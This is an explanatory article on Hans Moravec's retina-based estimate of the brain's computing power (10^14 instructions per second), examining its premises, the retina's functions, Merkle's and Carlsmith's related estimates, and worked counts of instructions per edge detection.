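# Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power from the retina

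## The estimate in outline, and what is needed to follow it

Moravec's retina estimate is a calculation of the computing power a machine would need to do what a human brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec took a small, well-understood piece of the nervous system, the retina at the back of the eye, and worked out how fast a computer would have to run to do the retina's job. He then multiplied that speed by the size of the brain relative to the retina. His 1998 version comes to 10^14, or 100 trillion, computer instructions per second.

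Moravec, in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), set the whole thing out in a few lines. The optic nerve, which runs from the retina to the brain, has about a million fibers. Moravec treated each fiber as carrying the result of one detection: a test for an edge, or for motion, in one small patch of the image. Robot-vision programs took about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection, and the retina seemed to get through about ten complete images per second. Therefore:

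10^6 fibers × 100 instructions per detection × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

That is the retina. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is by Moravec's reckoning about 100,000 times as large, so:

10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* gives the same 10^9 computations per second for the retina but only 10^13 for the brain, because he used a different ratio between the two. He noted in *The Universal Robot* that a billion computations per second was the power of a Cray 2, then one of the world's leading supercomputers.

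### Why a roboticist wanted the number

Moravec was at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute when he published the 1998 figure, but the question dates from his doctoral years at Stanford in the 1970s. His thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), describes a program that used camera images to drive a cart through 20-meter indoor courses, with three or four swerves around obstacles. Each course took about five hours, at roughly a millimeter per second. Outdoors, the shadows moved during the run, and Moravec listed this among the main reasons the cart did worse there.

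For most of the 1970s, AI laboratories worked on the PDP-10, which ran just under a million instructions per second, as Moravec recalled in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He was trying to do simple stereo vision, which means judging distance by comparing views from different positions. In a later memoir, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he wrote that the PDP-10 was "hugely insufficient" to do even that in real time. Matching the whole nervous system would take more computing power than this one basic function, and he wanted to know how much more.

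Moravec's advisor, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought instead that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy wrote that current ideas were not guaranteed to produce human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power, which he said was a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. So Moravec was then asking for about a million times the power of a machine that ran a million instructions per second, or about 10^12 instructions per second. This agrees with his later account of his first estimate.

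He had reached that first figure by estimating the number of switching operations in the brain and comparing them with switching in computer circuits. He did not start from the retina until the mid-1980s, when he redid the work more carefully for a book. He also used the new figure, together with the falling price of computing, to forecast when cheap machines would reach it. But the figure bears on only half of the quarrel with McCarthy, because engineers can use it to judge how large a computer to build but not whether anyone will know what to run on it.

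### The retina

Moravec chose the retina because it lies at the edge of the brain, where researchers can reach it even in a living animal, and because its function is straightforward compared with the rest of the brain. Its input is light, which an experimenter can control exactly, and all its output to the brain travels through a single nerve, the optic nerve.

The retina is a sheet of nerve tissue less than half a millimeter thick. Its neurons lie in three layers, separated by two thinner zones of synapses, the contacts where neurons pass signals to one another. Neurotorium's *eye and retina anatomy* sorts the neurons into five major classes. Photoreceptors, the rods and cones, turn light into a neural signal. They pass the signal to bipolar cells, which pass it to ganglion cells. The long output fibers of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve. The other two classes make sideways connections.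 Horizontal cells link neighboring points in the outer zone of synapses, where photoreceptors meet bipolar cells, and amacrine cells do the same in the inner zone, where bipolar cells meet ganglion cells. The photoreceptors lie against the back of the eyeball, so light must pass through all the other cells to reach them.

Each class is divided into types. In *How the Retina Works*, published in *American Scientist*, Helga Kolb counts one to four types of horizontal cell, 11 of bipolar cell, 22 to 30 of amacrine cell and about 20 of ganglion cell, though the numbers vary by species. The five "kinds" in Moravec's description are the classes.

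The most important number for the estimate is the ratio of the retina's neurons to its output fibers. The retina has about 100 million neurons, most of them photoreceptors, but only about a million ganglion cells, which is an average of a hundred neurons for each fiber of the optic nerve. The neurons between the photoreceptors and the optic nerve pick out features of the image and send them on in parallel channels, as Webvision's *How the Retina Works* (2026) describes, so the brain does not receive the raw image point by point.

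A ganglion cell responds mainly to light in one compact region of the retina, called its receptive field. A typical ganglion cell compares the light in a small patch at the center of this field with the light in the ring around it, which is called the center-surround operation. Suppose the center and surround both have a brightness of 80 on some arbitrary scale, as they might when the eye is viewing a blank wall. The difference is zero, and the cell signals little. If a shadow lowers the surround to 50, the difference becomes 30 and the cell's output changes. A million cells doing this side by side produce something like a map of the places where brightness changes. A motion detection is a similar comparison between the light at one moment and the light shortly before.

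### Instructions, MIPS and FLOP/s

An instruction is a single step in a computer program, such as fetching a number from memory, adding two numbers, or jumping to another part of the program if one number is larger than another. MIPS stands for million instructions per second. The retina's 10^9 instructions per second are 1,000 MIPS, and the brain's 10^14 are 100 million MIPS.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* illustrates these quantities with examples from robot vision at the time. With 1 MIPS, a program could track a white line on a mottled background. With 100 MIPS, it could follow a road, and Moravec thought 1,000 MIPS would be adequate for coarse three-dimensional awareness of the surroundings. His MIPS rating for an animal or a brain is the power of the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behavior, as he explained in *Power and Presence* (1998).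 He added that a general-purpose machine may use ten times the resources of one specialized for the task.

Later reviewers instead measure computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, with digits and an exponent.

MIPS cannot be converted to FLOP/s at a fixed rate. Many instructions do no arithmetic and only move data or control which instruction runs next. Early computers often needed several instructions for one floating-point operation, while later processors can do several such operations in a single clock cycle. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom compared the two measures across many historical computers in a 2008 report on whole brain emulation from the Future of Humanity Institute. The logarithms of MIPS and FLOP/s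 had a correlation of 0.79, so machines that were faster by one measure were generally faster by the other. But the constant of proportionality varied at least a hundredfold, so two computers with the same MIPS rating could differ that much in FLOP/s. A gap of less than about tenfold between a MIPS figure and a FLOP/s figure for the brain is therefore little evidence of a real difference.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a long review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith leaves Moravec's numbers in "calculations" per second and sets them beside FLOP/s figures from other work. That is reasonable when comparing powers of ten.

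### The functional and mechanistic methods

Carlsmith's review also gives names to the two main ways of making such an estimate. In the functional method, an estimator takes a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, finds how much computation the program uses, and scales that amount up to the whole brain. In the mechanistic method, the estimator counts the brain's neurons, synapses and signals and assigns an amount of computation to each.

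Moravec's retina calculation is functional, whereas his earlier count of switching operations was mechanistic in spirit. Carlsmith gives a modern example of a mechanistic estimate. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives an electrical pulse from another neuron every one to ten seconds. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 pulses per second. If capturing what matters about each pulse takes 1 to 100 FLOPs, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

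The weak point of the mechanistic method is that the estimator has to guess which details matter. Carlsmith gives the example of a computer chip, the V100, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and arrive at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times higher than the chip's actual rate of about 10^14 FLOP/s. An estimator who began with what the chip does, and with the computation needed to do the same thing another way, would avoid this error.

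The advantage of starting from the retina's function is that Moravec's arithmetic doesn't depend on what the horizontal, bipolar and amacrine cells do internally. It accounts for their work only through the 100 instructions a program needs to produce a similar result. Divided among the retina's 100 million neurons, 10^9 instructions per second come to ten per neuron per second. For the brain's 100 billion neurons, the figure is 1,000 per neuron per second. Moravec conceded that this is probably too little to simulate a neuron, which can fire a thousand finely timed pulses in that second. His figure was for "very efficient programs" that reproduce what assemblies of about a thousand neurons do together. The objection that 1,000 instructions cannot reproduce a neuron is therefore right, but it does not refute the estimate.

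A sound functional estimate also does not give the minimum computing power needed to match the brain. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of a builder who studies the only existing bridge to find out whether there are enough bricks to build one. The builder may learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how few a better design would use. Similarly, if Moravec's reasoning holds, a computer with 10^14 instructions per second would be fast enough to match the brain, given sufficient memory and the right software, but a different program might need fewer instructions per second.

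### The premises

The calculation rests on four premises, each of which could be wrong even if the others are right. One is that the retina's work amounts to a million edge and motion detections, ten times a second. If ganglion cells signal more than this, or signal it faster, Moravec's figure of 10^9 instructions per second is too low. Another is that each detection takes 100 instructions, a number he drew from the robot-vision programs he knew. It holds only if those programs did the same job as a ganglion cell, and did it about as well.

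The scaling ratio of 100,000 comes from comparing sizes. Other comparisons, such as the number of neurons, give different ratios. Because the estimate multiplies its factors together, an error in any one of them changes the total by the same proportion, and errors in the same direction compound. If the work per image, the computation per detection and the scaling ratio were each three times too low, the result would be 27 times too low.

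Moravec's remaining premise, which does not appear in the arithmetic, is that the retina is a fair sample of the brain. He assumed that a given amount of brain tissue does, on average, about as much computing as the same amount of retina. Without this assumption, there would be no reason to scale the retina's figure up to the whole brain, even if 10^9 instructions per second were exactly right.

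## What the retina is assumed to do: a million detections, ten times a second

Moravec's edge and motion tests are both subtractions. He wrote in 1998 that the signals in the optic nerve indicate "light intensity differences over space or time". The center-surround operation computes a difference over space, and the simplest kind of motion detection computes a difference over time.

### The center-surround operation

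In exact terms, the center-surround operation is a difference between two averages. If the center has n points and the surround has m points, the result D is:

D = (sum of brightness over the center) / n − (sum of brightness over the surround) / m

In the smallest version, the center is a single point and the surround is its eight neighbors. The grid below has a bright area (80 on an arbitrary scale) next to a dark area (50).

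| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Row 2 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Row 3 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

At row 2, column 2, the center and all eight neighbors are 80, so D is zero. In column 3, the center is still 80, but three of its neighbors are 50. The surround averages (5 × 80 + 3 × 50) / 8 = 68.75, and D is 11.25. In column 4, the center is 50, the surround averages 61.25, and D is −11.25. In column 5, D is zero again. Along this row, D is nonzero only on the two sides of the edge and zero in the uniform areas.

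Adding 20 to every point in the grid would not change D. D is zero for a steady gradient, such as columns of 50, 60 and 70, because the brighter and darker neighbors cancel. But if the light on the scene doubles, so that the two areas measure 160 and 100, D at the edge doubles to 22.5, so a program that used only this formula would mark the same edge more strongly at noon than at dusk.

Real ganglion cells only approximate the formula. *Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution* examines OFF midget ganglion cells, which respond to darkening and serve high-resolution vision. The cones that feed each of these cells form small groups, and the circuit combines the groups' signals nonlinearly. A model with such groups matched the cells' responses better than a linear model, which only adds and subtracts the cones' contributions.

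The operation also occurs outside the retina. *Recurrent circuits encode de novo visual center-surround computations* (Cui, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that circuits in the mouse's superior colliculus, a midbrain area that receives fibers from the retina, perform it anew.

### Motion detection

The corresponding formula for motion is:

M = (brightness of the patch now) − (brightness of the patch a moment ago)

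Suppose the edge in the grid moves one column to the left between two images. Row 2 changes from 80, 80, 80, 50, 50, 50 to 80, 80, 50, 50, 50, 50. M is −30 in column 3 and zero everywhere else.

The result shows that something changed in column 3, but a dimming lamp could produce the same value. To find the direction of motion, a program can compare each patch's new value with its neighbors' values from a moment earlier. The new value in column 3 is 50, which equals the old value in column 4 and differs by 30 from the old value in column 2, so the pattern has moved left. If a lamp dims over a uniform area, the new value differs equally from the old values on both sides, so the comparison gives no direction.

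*Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed* (Gollisch and Meister, 2010), a review of retinal computation, describes direction-selective ganglion cells, which fire strongly when a spot moves one way and not at all when it moves certain other ways. A movement across a tenth of the cell's receptive field is enough to produce the response. Moravec did not specify whether his motion detections included direction, but adding it takes a few more subtractions per patch.

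### One detection per fiber

Moravec could count detections at the optic nerve because it carries all of the retina's output. Counting one detection per fiber makes sense if each fiber carries one kind of information about one place.

Early recordings supported this picture. For their 1959 paper *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibers in a frog's optic nerve and looked for the stimulus that excited each one most. Each fiber drew on many rods and cones spread over a fairly large area, and responded mostly to the pattern of local variation in brightness there rather than to brightness itself. The fibers fell into four types.

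Moravec went further and described the output as "one-million-point images", which is wrong. Ganglion cells of each type cover the whole visual field, so the optic nerve carries many smaller images side by side. Roska and Meister (2014), in *The Retina Dissects the Visual Scene into Distinct Features*, put the number at 20. Estimates vary with the species and the date. Gollisch and Meister give about 17 types of ganglion cell for primates, and the Meister Lab at Caltech now gives about 30 without naming a species. E.J. Chichilnisky, a Stanford neuroscientist who is developing an artificial retina, estimated about 20 for humans and perhaps 40 for mice in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020*.

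With 20 types of cell, a million fibers make up 20 images that average 50,000 points each, or roughly 220 by 220. The images differ in resolution because one type is far more numerous than the others.

The correction does not change Moravec's total. Each fiber belongs to only one type, so 20 images of 50,000 points require the same million detections as one image of a million points. Multiplying his figure by 20 for the 20 types would count every fiber 20 times. The variety of types raises the total only if some of them require more computation than an edge or motion test.

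### Ten images per second

The retina's photoreceptors respond to light continuously, not in frames, so Moravec had to choose how often a program must repeat its tests to keep up. He based the rate on perception. Carlsmith reports that Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that people cannot distinguish separate frames faster than about 10 per second. At that rate, a million fibers produce 10 million detections per second, the total that appears in Moravec's essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*.

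Moravec granted in the same passage that people can detect flicker up to about 50 flashes per second if the light flickers at the frame rate. This undermines the choice of 10 per second, because visual information reaches the brain only through the optic nerve, so some ganglion cells must be signaling the faster flicker. Frames shown faster than 10 per second probably blend later, in the brain. The textbook section *Stroboscopic apparent motion* says that images persist for around 100 milliseconds in the visual cortex, which would correspond to 10 frames per second.

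If a program repeated its tests 50 times per second, Moravec's total would be five times higher. Even 50 may be too few, because following a flicker of 50 flashes per second takes at least one sample in each bright phase and one in each dark phase, or 100 samples per second. With everything else in the calculation unchanged, the results in instructions per second are:

| Repeats per second | Retina | Brain, at 100,000 times the retina |
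|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^9 | 10^14 |
| 50 | 5 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^14 |
| 100 | 10^10 | 10^15 |

Physiological evidence also supports the higher rates. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019*, Meister, a neurobiologist at Caltech, put the timescale of the retina's immediate response at ten milliseconds. Gollisch and Meister describe certain ganglion cells in the salamander that each fire a short burst when a new image appears. The cells fire earlier if their receptive fields have darkened and later if the fields have brightened, so the order of the first pulses already represents the image. A program that worked in steps of 100 milliseconds could lose this order. It is unknown whether human ganglion cells use the same code.

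The image on the retina also changes rapidly because the eye drifts and trembles slightly even when a person tries to hold it still. *Fixational eye movements enhance the precision of visual information* (Wu, Brackbill and colleagues, 2024) found that these movements sharpen the information that the primate retina sends. People typically hold their gaze for about 0.3 seconds before moving it, so a program running at Moravec's rate would process only about three images in that time.

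A rate much higher than 100 is harder to justify. *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz* (2015) gives 50 to 90 flashes per second as the usual limit for flicker but reports visible artifacts above 500 when a display contains fine edges. When the eye moves quickly, successive flashes land on different parts of the retina, and the viewer can see them as a pattern in space. The artifacts therefore do not mean that ganglion cells follow 500 flashes per second.

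Some fibers may not need the fastest rate. Suppose a tenth of the fibers needed 100 updates per second and 10 were enough for the rest. The fast fibers would require 10^9 instructions per second and the slow ones 0.9 × 10^9, so the retina's total would roughly double. The correction for frame rate is therefore between a factor of two and ten, depending on how many ganglion cells carry fast signals.

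### Merkle's version of the estimate

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist then at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, used a rate of 100 per second when he made a similar estimate a year after *Mind Children*. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, assumed that ganglion cells mainly perform center-surround computations or others of similar complexity. He allowed 100 "analog adds", or additions of continuous quantities, for each computation:

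100 additions × 100 times per second × 10^6 fibers = 10^10 additions per second

Merkle then scaled this up by the number of nerve cells. He estimated that the retina has 10^8 cells and the brain has between 10^10 and 10^12, or 100 to 10,000 times as many. This gave between 10^12 and 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain.

Merkle said his estimate agreed well with Moravec's 1988 figure of 10^13. The two agree because their differences cancel. Merkle's figure for the retina is ten times higher than Moravec's, but the middle of his range of ratios, 1,000, is ten times lower than the 10,000 Moravec used in 1988. Multiplying Merkle's retina figure by the ratio of 100,000 that Moravec adopted in 1998 would give 10^15.

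Merkle's figures are also hard to check because his source for both the 100 additions and the 100 repetitions was a private communication from Tom Binford, a computer-vision researcher. Merkle cited *Mind Children* and thanked Moravec for comments, so his estimate is a variation on Moravec's method, not an independent confirmation of it.

Merkle estimated the brain's computing power in three ways, one of which used the retina. In another, he multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second. The third was based on energy. He calculated that a nerve impulse uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules to travel one millimeter, and he allowed the brain 10 watts for useful computation. At that power, the brain's impulses can travel a combined distance of at most 2 × 10^15 millimeters per second. Merkle estimated that a signal passes about one synapse per millimeter,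 so this also limits the number of synapse operations per second. He concluded that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second, but the retina estimate supports only the lower part of that range.

### What edge and motion detection leave out

Both estimates treat the retina as a device for finding edges and changes. Gollisch and Meister argue that this view, which was standard in textbooks, does not fit the anatomy. The retina has at least 50 types of cell, far more than it would need to sharpen an image and adjust to the light, both of which the horseshoe crab does within its layer of photoreceptors. Gollisch and Meister therefore look for more specific computations and find several that go beyond Moravec's two tests.

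Some retinal cells detect specific kinds of motion. Because the eye is always moving, the whole image shifts constantly, and a simple change detector would respond everywhere. Object-motion-sensitive cells don't fire when the entire image moves together, but do when the patch in front of them moves differently from the background. Another type, found in mice, responds to a dark shape that expands, as an approaching object does, but not to one that moves sideways.

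Other computations compensate for delay. Even in bright light, a cone takes several tens of milliseconds to reach its peak response, during which a well-served tennis ball travels about two meters. In experiments, the activity among ganglion cells nevertheless keeps level with a moving object's true position or its leading edge, rather than trailing behind. Ganglion cells ahead of the object begin to respond early because their receptive fields extend into its path. A gain control, which reduces a cell's sensitivity after it has been active, then cuts off the response behind the object. This extrapolation fails at low contrast and works only over a certain range of speeds. When the object turns sharply, the activity continues straight ahead for a few tens of milliseconds before it catches up.

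The retina also responds when an expected stimulus is missing. If an experimenter shows a regular series of flashes and leaves one out, some ganglion cells fire a burst when the flash was due. One explanation is that the flashes set up an oscillation in the retina that continues after they stop. A rival explanation is that the combined signals from cells that respond to brightening and cells that respond to darkening are enough to produce much of the effect.

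During a saccade, a rapid jump of the eye, the image sweeps across the retina too fast to be useful, and many types of ganglion cell largely stop firing. Gollisch and Meister attribute this to amacrine cells, which inhibit the ganglion cells when the whole image moves. In *Suppression without inhibition*, Idrees, Baumann and colleagues (2022) attribute part of the loss of vision during saccades to a retinal process that does not require inhibition.

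Light adaptation solves the problem of noon and dusk in the grid example. Light levels vary over about nine powers of ten in a day, but a neuron's firing rate can cover only about two. The retina becomes less sensitive as the average light increases, so ganglion cells signal how much light objects reflect rather than how brightly the sun is shining. The retina also adapts to contrast and to patterns. After exposure to horizontal bars, it becomes less sensitive to horizontal patterns and more sensitive to vertical ones.

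Researchers are still adding to this list. In *Modular interneuron circuits control motion sensitivity in the mouse retina*, Jo, Deniz and colleagues (2023) studied two types of ganglion cell that are positioned to receive similar inputs, only one of which responds to object motion. Small differences in wiring make them behave differently. One type of amacrine cell inhibits the unresponsive type during local motion but makes no synapses with the responsive one. A different amacrine cell inhibits the unresponsive type when the whole image moves.

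Much of this evidence comes from animals other than humans. According to the review *What the salamander eye has been telling the vision scientist's brain*, researchers often discovered principles of retinal computation in the salamander and later confirmed them in other species. Gollisch and Meister write that researchers have confirmed several of the newer functions in primates. But they make an exception for the center of the fovea, the small area people use for their sharpest vision. Each ganglion cell there receives input from very few photoreceptors, so circuits that pool many inputs cannot work the same way.

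### Whether the omissions raise the cost

In a later account, Moravec described the figure of 10^9 as the computation needed for the retina's "edge and motion detecting functions", and he did not claim that it covered everything the retina does. How far his estimate falls short depends on how much more computation the other functions would need.

Light adaptation adds little computation. In the grid example, a program could divide D by the average brightness of the area, which takes a running average and one division per patch. When the light doubles, D and the average both double, so the result stays at 0.17 (11.25 / 65 before, 22.5 / 130 after). The biology is more complicated, but according to Open Philanthropy's notes, Meister said that a model with only three variables gets light adaptation about 80 percent right. He expected the main flow of signals from photoreceptors to ganglion cells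 to account for most of the computation, and adaptation for much less.

Contrast adaptation may take similarly little computation. In *Divisive suppression explains high-precision firing and contrast adaptation in retinal ganglion cells*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2016) modeled the input to one type of mouse ganglion cell by dividing the excitation by a delayed signal.

Detecting object motion takes more steps of the same kind. A rough version of the test would measure the change at each point, average the changes separately for the center and the background, and subtract one average from the other. An eye movement that changes both by 30 gives a result of zero, while an object that changes the center by 30 in front of a still background gives 30. This is a center-surround operation on motion instead of brightness. Gollisch and Meister build their models of these circuits from a few simple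 elements, mainly filters, thresholds and weighted sums.

A more generous estimate for such circuits counts their inputs. Gollisch and Meister say that a ganglion cell typically collects excitation from 10 to 100 bipolar-cell terminals. If a program assumes 100 terminals and uses three operations on each, to weight its signal, apply a threshold and add it to the total, each update takes 300 operations. At 100 updates per second, a million ganglion cells need 3 × 10^10 operations per second. This is 30 times Moravec's figure, and the faster update rate accounts for a factor of ten. The total leaves out the operations needed to compute the bipolar cells' own signals, although many ganglion cells can share those signals.

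Meister thought that a working model of the retina would need at most one "point neuron" per cell, a simple model that ignores the cell's shape. He expected that a program could use less computation by treating populations of cells together. Carlsmith cites a point-neuron model that takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, or 13,000 FLOP/s. For 100 million neurons, this comes to 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s without counting synapses, or about a thousand times Moravec's figure.

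These sums cover only the functions that researchers know about. Meister was optimistic about this, writing in *The Standard Model of the Retina* that most new reports about the retina fit squarely within the existing consensus. Chichilnisky was more cautious. His laboratory had recorded about 50 billion pulses from some 500,000 ganglion cells, but he thought even this might not be enough, because nobody can test every possible image. He thought researchers were "somewhat close" to reproducing the retina's output but could not match every pulse in every condition.

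Carlsmith considered the same question because some neural-network models of ganglion cells imply that the retina's work takes 10,000 to 100,000 times more computation than Moravec estimated. He wrote that he would be somewhat surprised if Moravec were right about edges and motion and the functions Moravec left out accounted for an increase that large. He thought the gap might arise partly because the networks predict exact spike trains, while Moravec was interested in the tasks the retina performs. The calculations above support Carlsmith's doubt, because even simulating every neuron falls short of a 10,000-fold increase. But his argument holds only if robot-vision programs can match the retina's edge and motion detections at about 100 instructions each.

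## The machine-vision benchmark: about 100 instructions per detection

Moravec took the figure of 100 instructions from his experience with robot-vision programs, not from a standard published test. In his 2004 memoir, he recalled that when he redid his calculations in the mid-1980s, he compared the known function of the retina with "roughly equivalent computer vision steps". He had been working on computer vision for more than a decade by then, so he knew how much computation such steps required, but their equivalence to the retina's was his own judgment.

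Moravec's wording varied over the years. In *The Senses Have no Future* (1997), he put an edge or motion detection at about 100 "computer operations", and a year later he wrote "instructions" instead. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) gives "a few hundred" instructions, even for a well-coded program, and his essay *Ripples and Puddles* gives "over 100 calculations".

Moravec did not raise his total for the retina along with the number of instructions per detection. At 300 instructions each, 10 million detections per second would take 3,000 MIPS, and a brain 100,000 times as large would take 300 million MIPS. But in 2000 he gave "over 1,000 MIPS" for the retina and almost 100 million MIPS for the brain, practically the same as in 1998. He evidently did not think a factor of two or three was worth correcting, and the figure of 100 instructions is no more precise than that.

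In his accounts from 1997, 1998 and 2000, Moravec did not name a program that took 100 instructions, give the size of the patch it examined or say which computer it ran on. Nobody can repeat the measurement without these details. A paper he wrote as a graduate student has a better-documented example.

### The 1976 calculation

Moravec's *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) gives the running time of a high-pass filter on a PDP-10. The filter subtracts from each pixel the average brightness of the area around it, which removes gradual changes and leaves fine detail. It differs from the center-surround operation only in that the average includes the pixel itself. In the grid from the previous section, the nine points around row 2, column 3 average 70, so the filter gives 80 − 70 = 10, where the center-surround formula gave 11.25. For a window of k points, the filter's result is always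 (k − 1)/k times D, so it finds the same edges.

A "tightly hand coded" version of the filter took at least 10 seconds on a 256 by 256 pixel image. Moravec multiplied by 16 to get 160 seconds for a million-pixel image, provided the computer could store one. That was doubtful because, by his figures, the PDP-10's memory held about 9.4 million bits, and a million pixels at eight bits each would fill 8 million of them.

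Next he estimated how many such operations the human visual system performs. He assumed that the visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina, and that it is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation. The eye handles ten images per second. That makes 1,000 operations on each of ten images, or 10,000 million-pixel operations per second. A PDP-10 completes 1/160 of an operation per second, so:

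10,000 operations per second × 160 seconds per operation = 1.6 million PDP-10s

Moravec then reduced this to 100,000 PDP-10s. He reasoned that a program may not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture, and that a general-purpose computer can take advantage of this. He allowed a factor of ten for this saving and rounded down. McCarthy disputed this paper in his comments.

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) also compared the brain with the PDP-10 without using vision. He assumed that the nervous system has 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not and can change once per millisecond. This gives up to 40 trillion bits of new information per second, about a million times the PDP-10's maximum. Moravec pointed out that he had derived the factor of a million in two different ways. But the filter calculation covers only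 the visual system, while the neuron count covers the whole nervous system, so the first result should have been well below the second.

Moravec did not say how many instructions the filter used for each pixel, but the paper contains enough to reconstruct the number. He took the PDP-10's instruction time to be roughly one microsecond. Ten seconds is therefore about 10^7 instructions, and the image has 65,536 pixels:

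10^7 instructions / 65,536 pixels ≈ 150 instructions per pixel

This reconstruction could be too low or too high. Since the filter took "at least" 10 seconds, 150 is the minimum if each instruction took a microsecond. But if the instructions averaged two microseconds, the count would be only 75.

The filter's running time can also be used to estimate the retina's computing power, though Moravec did not do this in 1976. Running one such operation on a million-pixel image ten times per second would require 1,600 PDP-10s. At a million instructions per second each, that is 1.6 × 10^9 instructions per second, less than twice the 10^9 he published in 1988. The later figure may well be based on filters like this one, though he did not say so.

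Moravec did not repeat the tenfold reduction for the retina. Repeating it would have given a total of 100 MIPS. He was right to leave it out, because a program that replaces the retina must supply a signal for every fiber of the optic nerve, including fibers whose patch of the image contains nothing of interest.

Moravec also wrote in 1976 that the computing power needed depends on how the task is programmed. Interpreted Lisp, which AI researchers favored because it made programs easier to write, would have needed 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s. At that rate, the 150 instructions per pixel become 1,500 to 15,000. Engineers who rewired the computers' components for this one task would have needed far fewer machines. The figure of 100 instructions therefore assumes efficient code on a general-purpose computer.

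### Counting the operations in one test

The filter is simple enough that its operations can be counted directly. Suppose the program averages a square window of w by w pixels. The obvious method is to read all w² pixels, add them up with w² − 1 additions, divide the sum by w² and subtract the result from the central pixel:

w² + (w² − 1) + 2 = 2w² + 1 operations per pixel

For a window of 3 by 3, this is 19 operations. For 7 by 7 it is 99, almost exactly Moravec's figure.

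But this method repeats most of its work, because when the window moves one pixel to the right, it still contains most of the same pixels. A faster program keeps a running sum for each column over the rows inside the window. In the grid example, with a 3 by 3 window, the column sums are 240, 240, 240, 150, 150 and 150. With the window centered on column 2, the total is 720. To move the window to column 3, the program subtracts the 240 of the column that leaves and adds the 150 of the column that enters, which gives 630. Dividing by 9 gives the average of 70, as before.

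When the program moves down to the next row of the image, it updates each column sum in the same way, by adding the pixel that enters at the bottom and subtracting the one that leaves at the top. The work per pixel is then:

- six operations to update a column sum (read the old sum and two pixels, add, subtract, and store the new sum)
- three to update the window's total (read the sum of the departing column, subtract it, and add the new one)
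- three to finish (read the central pixel, divide, and subtract)

That makes 12 operations, whatever the size of the window. The two programs produce identical results at the following costs per pixel:

| Window | Adding up every pixel | Running sums |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 19 | 12 |
| 7 by 7 | 99 | 12 |
| 11 by 11 | 243 | 12 |
| 31 by 31 | 1,923 | 12 |

With the largest window, the choice of algorithm changes the amount of computation 160-fold. Moravec found a similar difference in a real program. In the 1980s his laboratory developed a way for robots to build maps by collecting evidence about whether each cell of a grid was empty or occupied. Three-dimensional maps seemed to need too much computing until 1992, when "economies of scale and other tricks" reduced the computation a hundredfold, as he recounted in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*.

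These counts leave out the instructions a real program needs to compare each result with a threshold, store the outcome and keep track of its place in the image. If these add ten instructions per detection, the version with running sums needs 22, and 10 million detections per second need 220 MIPS. Simple motion detection takes even fewer instructions, with two reads and one subtraction.

A more realistic filter would need more operations. The windows in the table have sharp edges and weight every pixel equally, while in a ganglion cell's receptive field, light usually has less influence the farther it falls from the middle. A program can imitate this by averaging the image three times in succession, which produces a nearly bell-shaped weighting. Three rounds for the center and three for the surround, at about 11 operations each, take about 66 operations. Comparing the two adds a couple more,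 for a total of about 70, which is still below 100.

The resolution of the image also matters. The eye has roughly a hundred photoreceptors per optic-nerve fiber, so a program that started from separate light readings would need about 200 operations per detection just to read and add them. Moravec avoided this step by assuming a video image with about as many pixels as the optic nerve has fibers. Each camera pixel collects the light that falls on its whole area, which adds it up without using any instructions.

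This shortcut works only if the retina simply averages its photoreceptors' signals, which the circuits that feed the OFF midget ganglion cells do not do. To reproduce these cells' responses, a program would need a sharper image and would have to process each small group of cones separately. The previous section's rough estimate of 300 operations for a ganglion cell with 100 inputs allows for this processing and agrees with the "few hundred" instructions that Moravec gave in 2000.

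One hundred instructions is several times more than an efficient algorithm needs for a plain edge test, but a test that imitates more of the retina's circuitry would probably need a few times more than 100. Because the functional method estimates how much computing power would be enough, the estimate should be based on the most efficient program that does the job.

The shorter edge test could also offset Moravec's low frame rate. At 22 instructions per detection and 50 repeats per second, a million fibers take 1.1 × 10^9 instructions per second, which is close to his original figure.

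### The dispute over MIPS

An instruction on one computer may do more than an instruction on another. Anders Sandberg raised this problem in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and others, 1998). He wrote that a computer's MIPS rating is very sensitive to its architecture and to the benchmark, the program used to measure its speed. He thought MIPS probably worked well for comparing similar programs on similar machines, but doubted that it gave useful information about very different systems.

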